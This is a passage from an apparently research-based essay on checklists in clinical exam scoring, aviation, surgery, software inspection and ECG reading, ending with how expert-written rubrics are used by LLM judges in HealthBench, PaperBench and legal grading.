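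A single consultation can also include observable steps and matters of judgment. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had 92 students interview a patient simulated by AI. Teachers scored information gathering with about 40 checklist items and communication with ten broader criteria. Differences in strictness between teachers made up 23% of the unexplained variation in the information scores and 52% in the communication scores. An AI scorer, DeepSeek-V3, also agreed with the teachers more closely on information (0.54) than on communication (0.29). Part of that gap may come from the scale, since most students got nearly full marks for communication.

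High agreement on whether a student asked a question doesn't show that the question was worth asking. This matters less for a fixed procedure, because completing the steps is much of the skill. In a consultation, a checklist can be the more reliable method and still give both students in Chumley's headache example equal credit.

Some schools therefore use both formats at every station. In the British exam that Homer and colleagues studied, examiners completed a checklist and also gave an overall grade on a scale that included "borderline". The pass mark was the checklist score predicted for a borderline performance, based on how checklist scores rose with the overall grades. The examiners' holistic judgments therefore determined the checklist score that students needed to pass.

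## Checklists used while the work is being done

Examiners use checklists to grade clinical exams. Pilots, surgeons and nurses also use them during their own work, going through the items at a set moment so that nobody leaves out a step. In simulated operating-room emergencies, teams missed about a quarter as many critical steps with checklists as without them. Results for real patients are less consistent. Complications fell sharply after some hospitals introduced checklists but hardly changed at others. In a large Indian trial, staff using a checklist carried out many more of the recommended steps, but deaths did not measurably fall.

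### Forgetting familiar steps

On October 30, 1935, a prototype Boeing bomber, the Model 299, crashed on takeoff from Wright Field in Ohio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* describes its crew as very experienced. The official investigation ruled out structural failure and engine trouble, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*. The plane was uncontrollable because its rudder and elevator were still locked.

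A survivor recalls in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935* that neither he nor the pilot had unlocked the controls. Earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer as the lock, but the new bomber's locks were internal, so the crew no longer had a visible reminder to release them.

Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, cite checklists on US Air Service planes from 1920, before the accident that Air & Space Forces Magazine credits with creating the checklist. The crash may still have done a lot to spread the idea.

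Crews neglect steps because of distraction, fatigue, overload or complacency, according to Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation. More training in the steps does little to help, because the crew already knows them. With a written list, even a tired crew doesn't have to recall every item. Reading it at a fixed point, such as just before takeoff, also means nobody has to remember to start checking.

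People can still skip an item, especially after an interruption. Degani and Wiener quote estimates from research on nuclear power plants that people omit about 1 item in 100 from a written list, and about 3 in 1,000 if they mark off each item as they go. If omissions are independent, someone working through 20 items has an 18% chance of missing at least one, or 6% if they mark off each item.

### How pilots use their checklists

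On most airliners, one pilot reads each item aloud, and the other looks at the control and replies with its setting. The pilots have usually set the controls already, so the checklist is a second safeguard. If they forget a setting with probability $p$ and the check misses the mistake with probability $q$, the plane takes off with the wrong setting with probability

$$p \times q$$

If pilots forget the flaps once in 1,000 flights and the check misses one such mistake in 100, the plane takes off with the wrong setting once in 100,000 flights. But if the second pilot replies from memory without looking, the check misses almost every mistake and the risk rises back to nearly 1 in 1,000, even though both pilots have said the right words.

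Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, without telling them what the observations were for. Some pilots ran through the checklist from memory, including a few who touched the card but left it in its slot. Others replied as soon as they heard the item, without checking the control, or dealt with several items in one batch. One of the researchers watched six crews fly the Boeing 757, and two of those crews skipped the in-flight checklists for an entire flight.

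The same habit may have contributed to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 in Dallas, after the crew took off without extending the flaps. On the cockpit recording, one officer called out "flaps" and another gave the correct reply in less than a second, which left little time to check.

Familiarity makes this kind of mistake more likely. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because they were used to finding it there. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the actual setting instead of "set" or "checked". That should help most when the correct setting changes from flight to flight. The reply on the Delta flight did give a setting, but the crew could recite it from memory.

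Pilots seem to take emergency checklists more seriously than routine ones, because they rarely need them and know how serious a mistake could be. Routine checklists can come to feel like a nuisance, and they can distract the crew. In one set of 169 reports of distraction on airline flights, 22 listed the checklist itself as the cause, usually because the crew had too many other tasks at the same time.

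### Before-and-after studies in hospitals

Much of the medical enthusiasm for checklists began in Michigan's intensive care units. A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, promoted five precautions:

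- washing hands
- using full sterile barriers
- cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoiding the groin where possible
- removing catheters that patients no longer need

Staff used a checklist to make sure that colleagues followed the precautions, and could stop a non-emergency procedure if they didn't.

In 103 units, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. A typical unit had only about two infections per quarter to begin with, so preventing a couple of infections was enough to reach zero. But the mean rate also fell, from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and a statistical model estimated an overall reduction of 66%.

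The checklist was only one part of the project. Hospitals also set up supply carts, gave the units regular figures on their infections and ran a wider safety program. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in their units' catheter kits. Six weeks after a letter to their chief executives, 64% stocked it in the carts. A doctor who finds the right antiseptic on the cart may use it without a checklist.

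Pronovost and colleagues didn't measure how often staff followed the precautions, and they couldn't separate the effects of the project's parts. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that greater attention to the problem, not the specific measures, might explain the result. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, reports that the lower rates persisted in a follow-up study and credits the project with popularizing checklists.

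The World Health Organization's surgical checklist followed in 2008. Its 19 items include the patient's identity, allergies and antibiotics, and the team confirms them aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients treated before they introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

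The researchers also recorded whether each team completed six safety steps. The table gives the percentage of patients before and after at each hospital. Hospitals 1 to 4 are in high-income countries.

| Hospital | All six steps | Antibiotics given correctly | Any major complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 → 94.2 | 98.1 → 96.9 | 11.6 → 7.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 → 55.3 | 56.9 → 76.9 | 7.8 → 6.3 |
| 3 | 30.8 → 51.0 | 83.8 → 87.7 | 13.5 → 9.7 |
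| 4 | 67.1 → 63.7 | 80.0 → 81.8 | 7.5 → 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 29.8 → 96.2 | 21.4 → 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.4 → 18.1 | 25.4 → 50.6 | 10.1 → 9.7 |
| 7 | 46.7 → 92.1 | 42.5 → 91.7 | 12.4 → 8.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 → 51.7 | 18.2 → 77.6 | 6.1 → 3.6 |

Hospital 5 fits the idea that a reminder prevents a harmful omission. Its teams had often failed to give antibiotics at the right time, and when they began to do so, surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The idea doesn't explain the results at Hospital 1, where complications fell by about 40% even though teams were already completing the six steps for 94% of patients and that figure didn't change.

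Results were very different in Ontario, where the province pressed all hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist and report publicly on its use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed (3.86% to 3.82%). The hospitals reported very high compliance.

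### Randomized trials

The clearest evidence that checklists prevent omissions comes from simulation. Hoffman's *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events* describes a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues on operating-room emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. These emergencies demand a fast, coordinated response, but any one clinician rarely sees them. Seventeen teams worked through 106 scenarios. Each team used checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory for the rest.

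Teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them, and every team improved. Each team worked both with and without the checklists, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. But the trial measured only whether teams carried out the steps, and no real patients were at risk. The checklists were also new to the teams, who had not had time to start reciting them by rote.

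*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports a Norwegian trial with real patients. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the surgical checklist to five specialties in two hospitals, one after another in random order, which is called a *stepped-wedge* design. If complications fall in each specialty when it starts using the checklist, a general improvement over time is a less likely explanation than in a simple before-and-after study.

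Complications fell from 19.9% before the rollout to 11.5% in operations where staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after the rollout, the rate fell by 7.5 percentage points, to about 12.4%. These figures imply a rate of about 15% in operations where staff used only part of the checklist or none of it. That is also well below 19.9%, so something other than completing the checklist probably contributed to the fall.

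A change in the patients could explain the effect, since orthopedic cases rose from 33% to 55% of the total. The effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and time, although such adjustments are never perfect. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. In the smaller hospital they fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, but it is harder to credit the checklist with that fall because most patients there were having general surgery, the one specialty where complications did not fall significantly.

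The CHECKLIST-ICU trial randomly assigned 118 Brazilian intensive care units to usual care or to a program of daily checklists, goal setting and prompts about 11 aspects of care. In the units using the program, 32.9% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care units. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the odds of death were about the same (odds ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.26).

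Fierce Healthcare's *Quality improvement intervention with checklists failed to cut ICU mortality* reports improvements in six areas of care, including less heavy sedation and better use of catheters, but no improvement in catheter infections or in pneumonia among patients on ventilators. The Hospitalist notes that the program had limited success in changing care and ran for only six months, so a longer one might have done better.

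The BetterBirth trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh changed practice much more. *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau et al., 2017) describes 60 matched pairs of birth facilities. One facility in each pair received a childbirth checklist and eight months of coaching. Two months after coaching began, birth attendants in those facilities carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% in the others. At 12 months, after the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

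However, across about 157,000 births, the baby or mother died or the mother had a severe complication in 15.1% of births at facilities with the program and 15.3% at facilities without it. The trial's size makes this result hard to dismiss. But observers recorded the practices at fewer than 5,000 births, and attendants may have been more careful when someone was watching.

### Why the results differ

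In a before-and-after study, a general improvement can look like the effect of a checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year partly for this reason. This problem can't account for all the positive results, because the Norwegian trial, which had a stronger design, found a benefit too. It also doesn't explain why the eight hospitals and Ontario got such different results from the same kind of comparison. The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a drop in deaths anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

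Teams may also have ticked items without doing them. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, and their figures can't show whether a surgeon stopped to listen or a nurse filled in the form afterwards. Pilots' behavior makes this explanation plausible, but it doesn't fit BetterBirth, where observers saw attendants carry out more of the practices.

There the link between the steps and the outcome may have been too weak. Suppose a step prevents a fraction $e$ of bad outcomes when staff carry it out, and a checklist raises the share of patients who get it from $a_0$ to $a_1$. Bad outcomes then fall by

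$$\frac{e\,(a_1 - a_0)}{1 - e\,a_0}$$

If the 18 birth practices together prevented a fifth of bad outcomes, raising their use from 42% to 73% would reduce bad outcomes by about 7%, and raising it from 44% to 62% would reduce them by about 4%. The trial could not have detected either reduction, because its 95% interval ran from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. A checklist can prompt an attendant to have resuscitation equipment ready, but it doesn't give the attendant the skill to revive a newborn.

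The same formula helps explain the surgical results. In the eight hospitals, correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83% of patients. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which this step alone reduced wound infections by 33% to 88%. The formula predicts that infections would fall by 11% to 46%, and they fell by 45%. Antibiotics could therefore explain nearly all of the drop, but only if they work as well as the most favorable estimate. A hospital that already gives antibiotics correctly has much less to gain from a reminder.

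Changes in teamwork are the most likely explanation for Hospital 1's results, though the study can't confirm this. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before. The checklist required staff to introduce themselves, discuss what might go wrong and review concerns at the end, but the researchers couldn't measure how well they did these things. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew the study was under way. Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this doesn't rule out that effect, because a team can feel observed even when no data collector is present.

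Opinion on surgical checklists remains divided. AHRQ PSNet's note on the Norwegian trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* (2015), says that conflicting results had tempered the early enthusiasm. A more recent review of heart surgery, *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, still associates the checklists with fewer complications and deaths, and attributes some of the improvement to better communication. If communication accounts for much of the benefit, requiring hospitals to complete the form could easily fail to produce it.

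### Compliance as a measure of quality

Managers can raise compliance figures fairly easily. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* examined 1,437 surgical checklists from a Croatian hospital between April 2024 and May 2025. A letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit raised the completeness of the forms from 78% to 95%, and the section for staff information reached 100%. These figures measure how fully staff filled in the forms, which they can do without having the conversation the forms are meant to record.

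Low compliance rates are more informative than high ones. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgery center in Nepal, found that 38% of emergency operations had no completed checklist and that the team paused before the incision in only 67% of them. People are most likely to forget a step under the pressure of an emergency, which is also when a pause is hardest to fit in.

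Even an accurate record of the steps may be a poor guide to how good the care was. Across the eight hospitals in the table, the share of patients who received all six steps had almost no relationship with the complication rate, either before or after the checklist was introduced (the rank correlations, calculated from the table, are close to zero). Anyone who had ranked the hospitals by compliance would therefore have learned almost nothing about which had the fewest complications. This doesn't show that the steps are useless, because there were only eight hospitals and they treated very different patients.

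Hospital 5 would have come last in such a ranking, with a score of zero both times, even though it improved the most. Its teams almost never recorded an examination of the patient's airway before anesthesia, which was one of the six steps. That step probably mattered less there than the antibiotics did, because fewer than a fifth of the hospital's patients had a general anesthetic. But under an all-or-nothing score, missing either step was enough to fail a patient's care.

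An evaluator can reasonably treat a missing critical step as a failure, just as they would a wrong dose in a discharge letter. But completing every step is much weaker evidence that the work was done well. A surgical team can confirm the patient's identity, give the antibiotics on time and count every sponge, and the surgeon can still operate badly. Those steps don't show how well the surgeon cut or stitched, or whether the operation was a good idea.

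## Checklists used to find faults

A reviewer can also use a checklist to decide where to look for mistakes in finished work. This kind of list names types of fault or places where faults tend to occur, whereas pilots' and surgeons' lists name steps to carry out. Software engineers use such lists to inspect documents and code, and doctors use them to recheck a diagnosis. Experiments on whether reviewers find more faults with a list have given conflicting results. Lists have worked best when they named the relevant feature and the reviewer could go back and examine it.

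### Three ways to inspect a specification

Before programmers write code, someone usually writes a requirements specification, which sets out what the software must do. In an inspection, several reviewers read the specification separately, note its faults and then meet to combine their findings. They can read it in different ways:

- In *ad hoc reading*, every reviewer looks for anything that seems wrong, relying on experience.
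- In *checklist reading*, every reviewer gets the same questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- In *scenario reading*, each reviewer follows a different procedure for finding one class of fault. *Perspective-based reading* is similar, but each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document, such as a tester.

Supporters of scenarios argue that checklist questions are too general. A reviewer who asks whether all interfaces are clearly defined still has to work out how to check. Reviewers with the same list may also find the same faults and miss the same ones.

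But a team that divides up the work loses the benefit of having several people look for the same fault. If each reviewer notices a given fault with probability $p$, independently of the others, a team of three finds it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

If $p$ is 10%, the team finds the fault 27% of the time. If one reviewer instead specializes in that class of fault and the other two each notice it only 5% of the time, the specialist has to find it at least 19% of the time for the team to do as well. If nobody specializes in it and each of the three notices it only 5% of the time, the team's chance falls to 14%. Specializing therefore helps only if the procedures make reviewers much better at finding their own class of fault, and if those classes cover enough of what can go wrong.

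### Evidence for scenarios

In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili tested the three methods on 48 computer science graduate students. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels (42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (26). Some of the faults were already in the documents and the rest arose while the researchers were adapting the documents; none were planted. Reviewers had two hours to read each specification before their team met.

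The checklist combined detailed questions from several companies' lists. The researchers then turned some of its items into three sets of procedures for finding inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions. The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found.

| Reviewers and specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
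| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row. The checklist was no better than ad hoc reading for the students and significantly worse for the professionals, although the professionals used each method in only four inspections. Every reviewer, including the ad hoc readers, received a general classification of faults, so the result shows only that adding detailed questions to a short list of categories didn't help.

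The professionals may have found fewer faults than the students because most of each specification was in a formal notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

Reviewers who were assigned specific kinds of faults still seem to have noticed others. The scenarios covered fewer than half of the known faults, but the student teams that used them found slightly more than half on average, so they must have found some that nobody had been assigned to look for.

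The team meetings didn't help. Professionals first noticed 5.0% of the known faults at a meeting, but their teams left out another 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked reviewers out of some faults, and that reviewers may have forgotten or been unable to reconstruct others.

The researchers had teams that started with scenarios use them again for the second specification, so that the procedures wouldn't influence later ad hoc or checklist reading. As a result, they couldn't rule out that the teams using only scenarios were simply better to begin with. The detection rates also don't count false alarms, which take up a development team's time.

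### Replications that disagreed

Other researchers have not consistently found the same advantage. In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) reused the original experiment's materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better, though they confirmed that meetings did not raise the detection rate. They had difficulty applying the materials in their own setting, where people had different skills and a different culture. That may explain the result, since Porter and Votta suspected that each organization would need its own scenarios.

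A scenario gives a reviewer both a narrower task and a procedure for doing it. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) isolated the effect of the procedure by comparing scenarios with focused checklists. Both gave the reviewer a single perspective, but only the scenarios gave active guidance on how to read. The study, of 43 graduate students, found no evidence that this guidance affected how many defects they found or how efficiently they found them. The students also accepted the focused checklists more readily. If scenarios do help, the narrower task may matter more than the procedure, and a short checklist can also narrow the task.

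A later review further weakens the case for assigned roles. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading*, combined the available experiments on that method. Teams using it on requirements documents did better than ad hoc readers but worse than teams using checklists. This suggests that checklists beat ad hoc reading, the opposite of the result with the Lucent professionals, though the comparison is indirect.

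Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias in these experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about the original scenario results too, because Porter and colleagues tested scenarios they had designed themselves. The evidence doesn't establish a ranking of the three methods. The content of a checklist probably matters more than whether a team uses one, since a question like "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" helps a reviewer much less than a question about one particular kind of inconsistency.

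### Rechecking an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of traces. A doctor reading one has to check several features, including the heart's rate and rhythm, but can easily stop after finding the first abnormality.

Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, studied 15 cardiology fellows with at least eight years' experience of reading ECGs. The fellows read 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way. They then rechecked six without a checklist and the other six with a checklist of five things to examine: rate, rhythm, enlarged chambers, signs of poor blood supply, and the intervals between waves. Missed and wrong diagnoses both counted as errors.

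| | Rechecked without a list | Rechecked with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before rechecking | 148 | 134 |
| Errors after rechecking | 145 | 108 |
| Readings that improved | 8 | 19 |
| Readings that got worse | 7 | 4 |

When the fellows rechecked ECGs without the checklist, they introduced almost as many errors as they corrected. With the checklist, they corrected more errors and didn't introduce more new ones, but about four fifths of the original errors remained. Rechecking also took longer with the checklist (63 seconds on average, compared with 35). Every fellow rechecked without the checklist first, and the two sets of ECGs were different, so practice or easier ECGs could explain some of the improvement.

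A second experiment dealt with the problem of order by randomizing it. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) had 16 cardiology residents recheck 12 ECGs, half with a checklist and half with only an instruction to check their interpretation. The residents corrected a net 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 with the instruction alone.

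The researchers also tracked the residents' eye movements. With the checklist, residents looked at 65% of the ECG's 12 views of the heart while rechecking, compared with 55% without it. They also made more small eye movements within a single view, which suggests they were examining details again. But they also spent 50% longer on the task, and the extra time alone might explain the benefit.

Another of the group's experiments suggests that doctors need to go back to the evidence when they use a checklist. Medical residents examined a heart simulator, made a diagnosis and then reviewed it with a list. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information while using the list, according to *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table of studies from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Going through the items from memory didn't help, presumably because doctors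 can't recall a heart murmur they missed.

Two larger studies found no benefit from ECG checklists. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019), Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues randomly assigned 61 doctors to receive a list of ECG features, a list of common thinking errors or no list. Neither list significantly improved performance, even though the researchers had designed half of the ECGs to mislead.

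In the other study, 31 Spanish pediatricians checked ECGs for signs that a child was at risk of sudden cardiac death. *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports that pediatricians with a ten-item checklist identified 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs, compared with 79.2% for those without it. The checklist group correctly cleared 83.3% of the other ECGs, compared with 79.8% for the group without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

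Timing could explain the conflict. In these two studies, doctors used the list during their first reading, whereas the clearest benefits came from using it to recheck a finished reading. But the 2013 experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its cardiology fellows made about 1.1 errors per ECG when they used the list from the start on six new ECGs, compared with 1.6 in their first unaided readings. The new ECGs may just have been easier.

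Expertise is another possible reason. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist can't help much when a reader lacks the necessary knowledge. A cardiologist may need only a reminder to check the intervals, but a pediatrician who measures an interval wrongly will also answer the checklist question about it wrongly.

### Lists of diagnoses and reminders to think again

Some medical checklists name possible diagnoses instead of features to examine. Others only prompt doctors to reconsider, with questions such as "What else could this be?" *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches by having 90 medical students each diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath.

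One group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instruction and a list of 17 diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers warned this group that the right answer might not be on the list.

| What students received | Considered the right diagnosis | Chose the right diagnosis | Average confidence (out of 100) |
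|---|---|---|---|
| No help | not recorded | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to list and rank diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Instruction and a list without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 |
| Instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the correct diagnosis. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no help, though this difference could be due to chance. The list mainly reminded students of a diagnosis they might not have thought of. It doesn't seem to have made them investigate more thoroughly, because they ordered about the same number of tests in every condition.

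From these figures it is possible to estimate how complete a list has to be. If the right diagnosis is on the list in a share $s$ of cases, students' expected accuracy is

$$0.75s + 0.43(1-s)$$

If $s$ is above about 31%, this exceeds the 53% that students achieved with the instruction alone. A sensible list for a common complaint should contain the right diagnosis much more often than that, so even an incomplete list could be worth using.

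The effect on confidence is more worrying. After adjustment for case difficulty and the students' accuracy, both versions of the list raised confidence by about 10 points compared with no help. A student whose list lacked the right diagnosis therefore gained about as much confidence as one whose list contained it, and might be less likely to keep looking.

Lists of diagnoses can also do harm when a case is easy. In a study of Japanese medical students by Shimizu and colleagues, which AHRQ describes, such a list improved accuracy on difficult cases but reduced it on easy ones. A student who has already recognized the illness gains nothing from seeing alternatives and may switch to one of them. In the study by Furuhashi and colleagues, the small model made a similar mistake when it marked down a correct answer after working through a checklist.

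General reminders have a poor record. In the same Japanese study, a list with items such as "Did I obtain a complete medical history?" did not help with easy or difficult cases. AHRQ also describes a randomized trial in which four questions under the mnemonic SLOW, including what would follow if the opposite were true, had no effect on accuracy. Like the broad questions in a software checklist, they prompt people to look harder without showing them where to look. But specific lists haven't been proven in practice either. In a trial with primary care physicians seeing real patients, a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference.

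### Faults that are not on the list

Software teams build their checklists from the lessons of earlier inspections. Therefore, a new kind of fault gets onto the list only after someone has found it another way. A checklist can also omit known dangers. One of the five dangerous ECGs in the Spanish study showed frequent premature heartbeats, which none of the ten checklist items named. The published results don't show how many pediatricians missed that ECG, so it's unclear whether the omission contributed to the checklist's poor result.

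Some faults on a checklist have no particular location in the document. A reviewer can check a stated temperature limit by finding the line that gives it, but a missing requirement has no line to find. "Is anything missing?" is a poor prompt because the reviewer has to imagine what a complete document would contain. A procedure can turn part of that question into a search, for instance by having the reviewer go through every input and look for the system's response, but this works only for omissions that somebody has anticipated.

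In medicine, Sibbald and colleagues similarly recommend lists of key features for well-defined tasks, such as reading an ECG or a chest X-ray, but not for a patient who complains of general fatigue, because nobody can predict which features will matter. For such patients, they suggest the doctor ask which findings should be present if the diagnosis is right, and which would point to something else. These questions are more specific than "think again", but the doctor still has to work out which findings to check.

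Faults in a design as a whole are even harder to put on a checklist. Each requirement for a cruise control might be clear and consistent with the others, yet the system might solve the wrong problem for drivers. The software experiments provide almost no evidence about such faults, because they scored teams against an answer key of individual faults. A reviewer who rejected the entire approach would probably have received no credit.

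A reviewer can reduce the risk of a narrow search by reading the work and writing down any concerns before turning to the checklist. The cardiology fellows worked in this order when they rechecked their ECGs. This preserves whatever an experienced reader would notice unprompted. Hammond's engineers worked in a similar order for much the same reason. None of these experiments tested whether reading first helps people find faults that the checklist leaves out.

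## Expert-written criteria for AI answers in medicine, research, law and writing

An LLM judge can grade AI answers using criteria that specialists write for each question, or using the same general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, for every question. In medicine and law, judges have mostly done better with criteria written for the question. But specific criteria can also mislead. When sections of research papers were graded with detailed rubrics written by a model, the AI version scored higher than the expert's original every time.

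### Medical conversations

For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion for its conversation, and the score is the answer's points, after deductions, divided by the total positive points available. Chen and colleagues call such rubrics *atomic* because each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement.

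*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) includes an example in which a woman in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine criteria worth 75 points in total and five that each deduct 10. An answer earns 7 points for explaining what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first. It loses 10 for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor couldn't perform on herself. A judge with only a general criterion such as "completeness" might not think to look for either.

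Having experts write the criteria doesn't prevent every problem. Four of the criteria, worth 37 of the 75 points, are about getting to a better-equipped facility, so one piece of advice can determine about half the score. Two others seem to conflict, since an answer gains 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labor but loses 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure for the same problem.

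On 34 of HealthBench's criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to Nagl. These are consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, so the result doesn't show how well a judge applies a criterion that appears in only one, such as the advice about the umbilical cord.

Dhole tested how specific the criteria need to be. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family of models scored a good and a bad answer to each HealthBench question, under four conditions:

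- no rubric, just a single score
- five general criteria (accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and following instructions)
- 37 narrower criteria, each shared by many questions
- the physicians' criteria for that particular question

Judges picked the good answer most often with the question-specific criteria, less often with the 37 shared criteria, and less often still with no rubric. Broader criteria produced many ties because judges often decided that both answers met them.

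The way the bad answers were made favored the specific criteria, though. The good answers came from physicians, while a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer will probably miss much of what the physicians wanted for this question, so their criteria should easily identify it as bad. A harder test would compare two sensible answers, one with a subtle medical mistake.

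When a small Qwen model graded the physicians' own answers to 300 questions against the physicians' criteria, the answers earned an average of only 37% of the available points. A rubric can list everything that might be worth saying, while a physician replying to a patient usually mentions a few things. A low score may therefore mean that an answer is short, and a model that writes more has more chances to earn points.

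### Replicating research papers

*PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, splits a much larger task into criteria. An AI agent must reproduce the main results of a machine learning paper from scratch, writing and running its own code. The rubrics cover 20 papers and contain 8,316 separately graded requirements, more than 400 per paper. Each rubric is a tree with yes-or-no requirements at the bottom, such as implementing a particular step of the method. Each higher branch gets a weighted average of the scores below it.

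Replication is well suited to explicit criteria because the paper already describes most of the work and nobody has to decide whether the research was a good idea. The papers' authors also helped write the rubrics, so they could supply details missing from the published text.

The LLM judge, built on OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading, where 1 would mean matching the human grades exactly. With hundreds of requirements per paper, random mistakes largely cancel out, but systematic ones don't. Suppose an agent meets a fraction $p$ of the requirements. If the judge wrongly fails a fraction $a$ of those the agent met and wrongly passes a fraction $b$ of those it didn't, the expected score with equal weights is

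$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If a judge wrongly fails 10% of the requirements an agent meets and wrongly passes 10% of those it doesn't, an agent that meets 20% of the requirements scores 26%, and one that meets 40% scores 42%. The gap shrinks, but the better agent still scores higher. If the weaker agent writes code that looks complete but doesn't work, the judge might wrongly pass 30% of its failures instead. The weaker agent would then also score 42% despite meeting half as many requirements, and adding requirements wouldn't correct this.

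### Legal answers

Nagl concludes from a review of studies up to October 2026 that a rubric written for the task improves agreement between LLM judges and human graders more than anything else does, even though a good legal answer can differ from the solution its examiner had in mind.

AI judges given only general criteria have performed poorly in law. In one study, the correlation between such a judge's scores and those of legal experts was only 0.02 to 0.08. In another study, of German law exams, a judge without the sample solution or grading scheme had an agreement with human graders (weighted kappa) of 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law. With both documents, its agreement rose to 0.60 and 0.91. However, the same material lowered agreement for one of the models, GPT-5.1, and the study included only 87 scripts.

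General criteria can work if the judge also has a reference solution. One judge given ten general criteria and a reference solution produced scores that correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. The key seems to be giving the judge information about what an answer to the specific question should contain, through either a rubric or a solution.

Results from American law exams were similar. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a simple prompt. Scoring each element of the rubric separately brought no further improvement.

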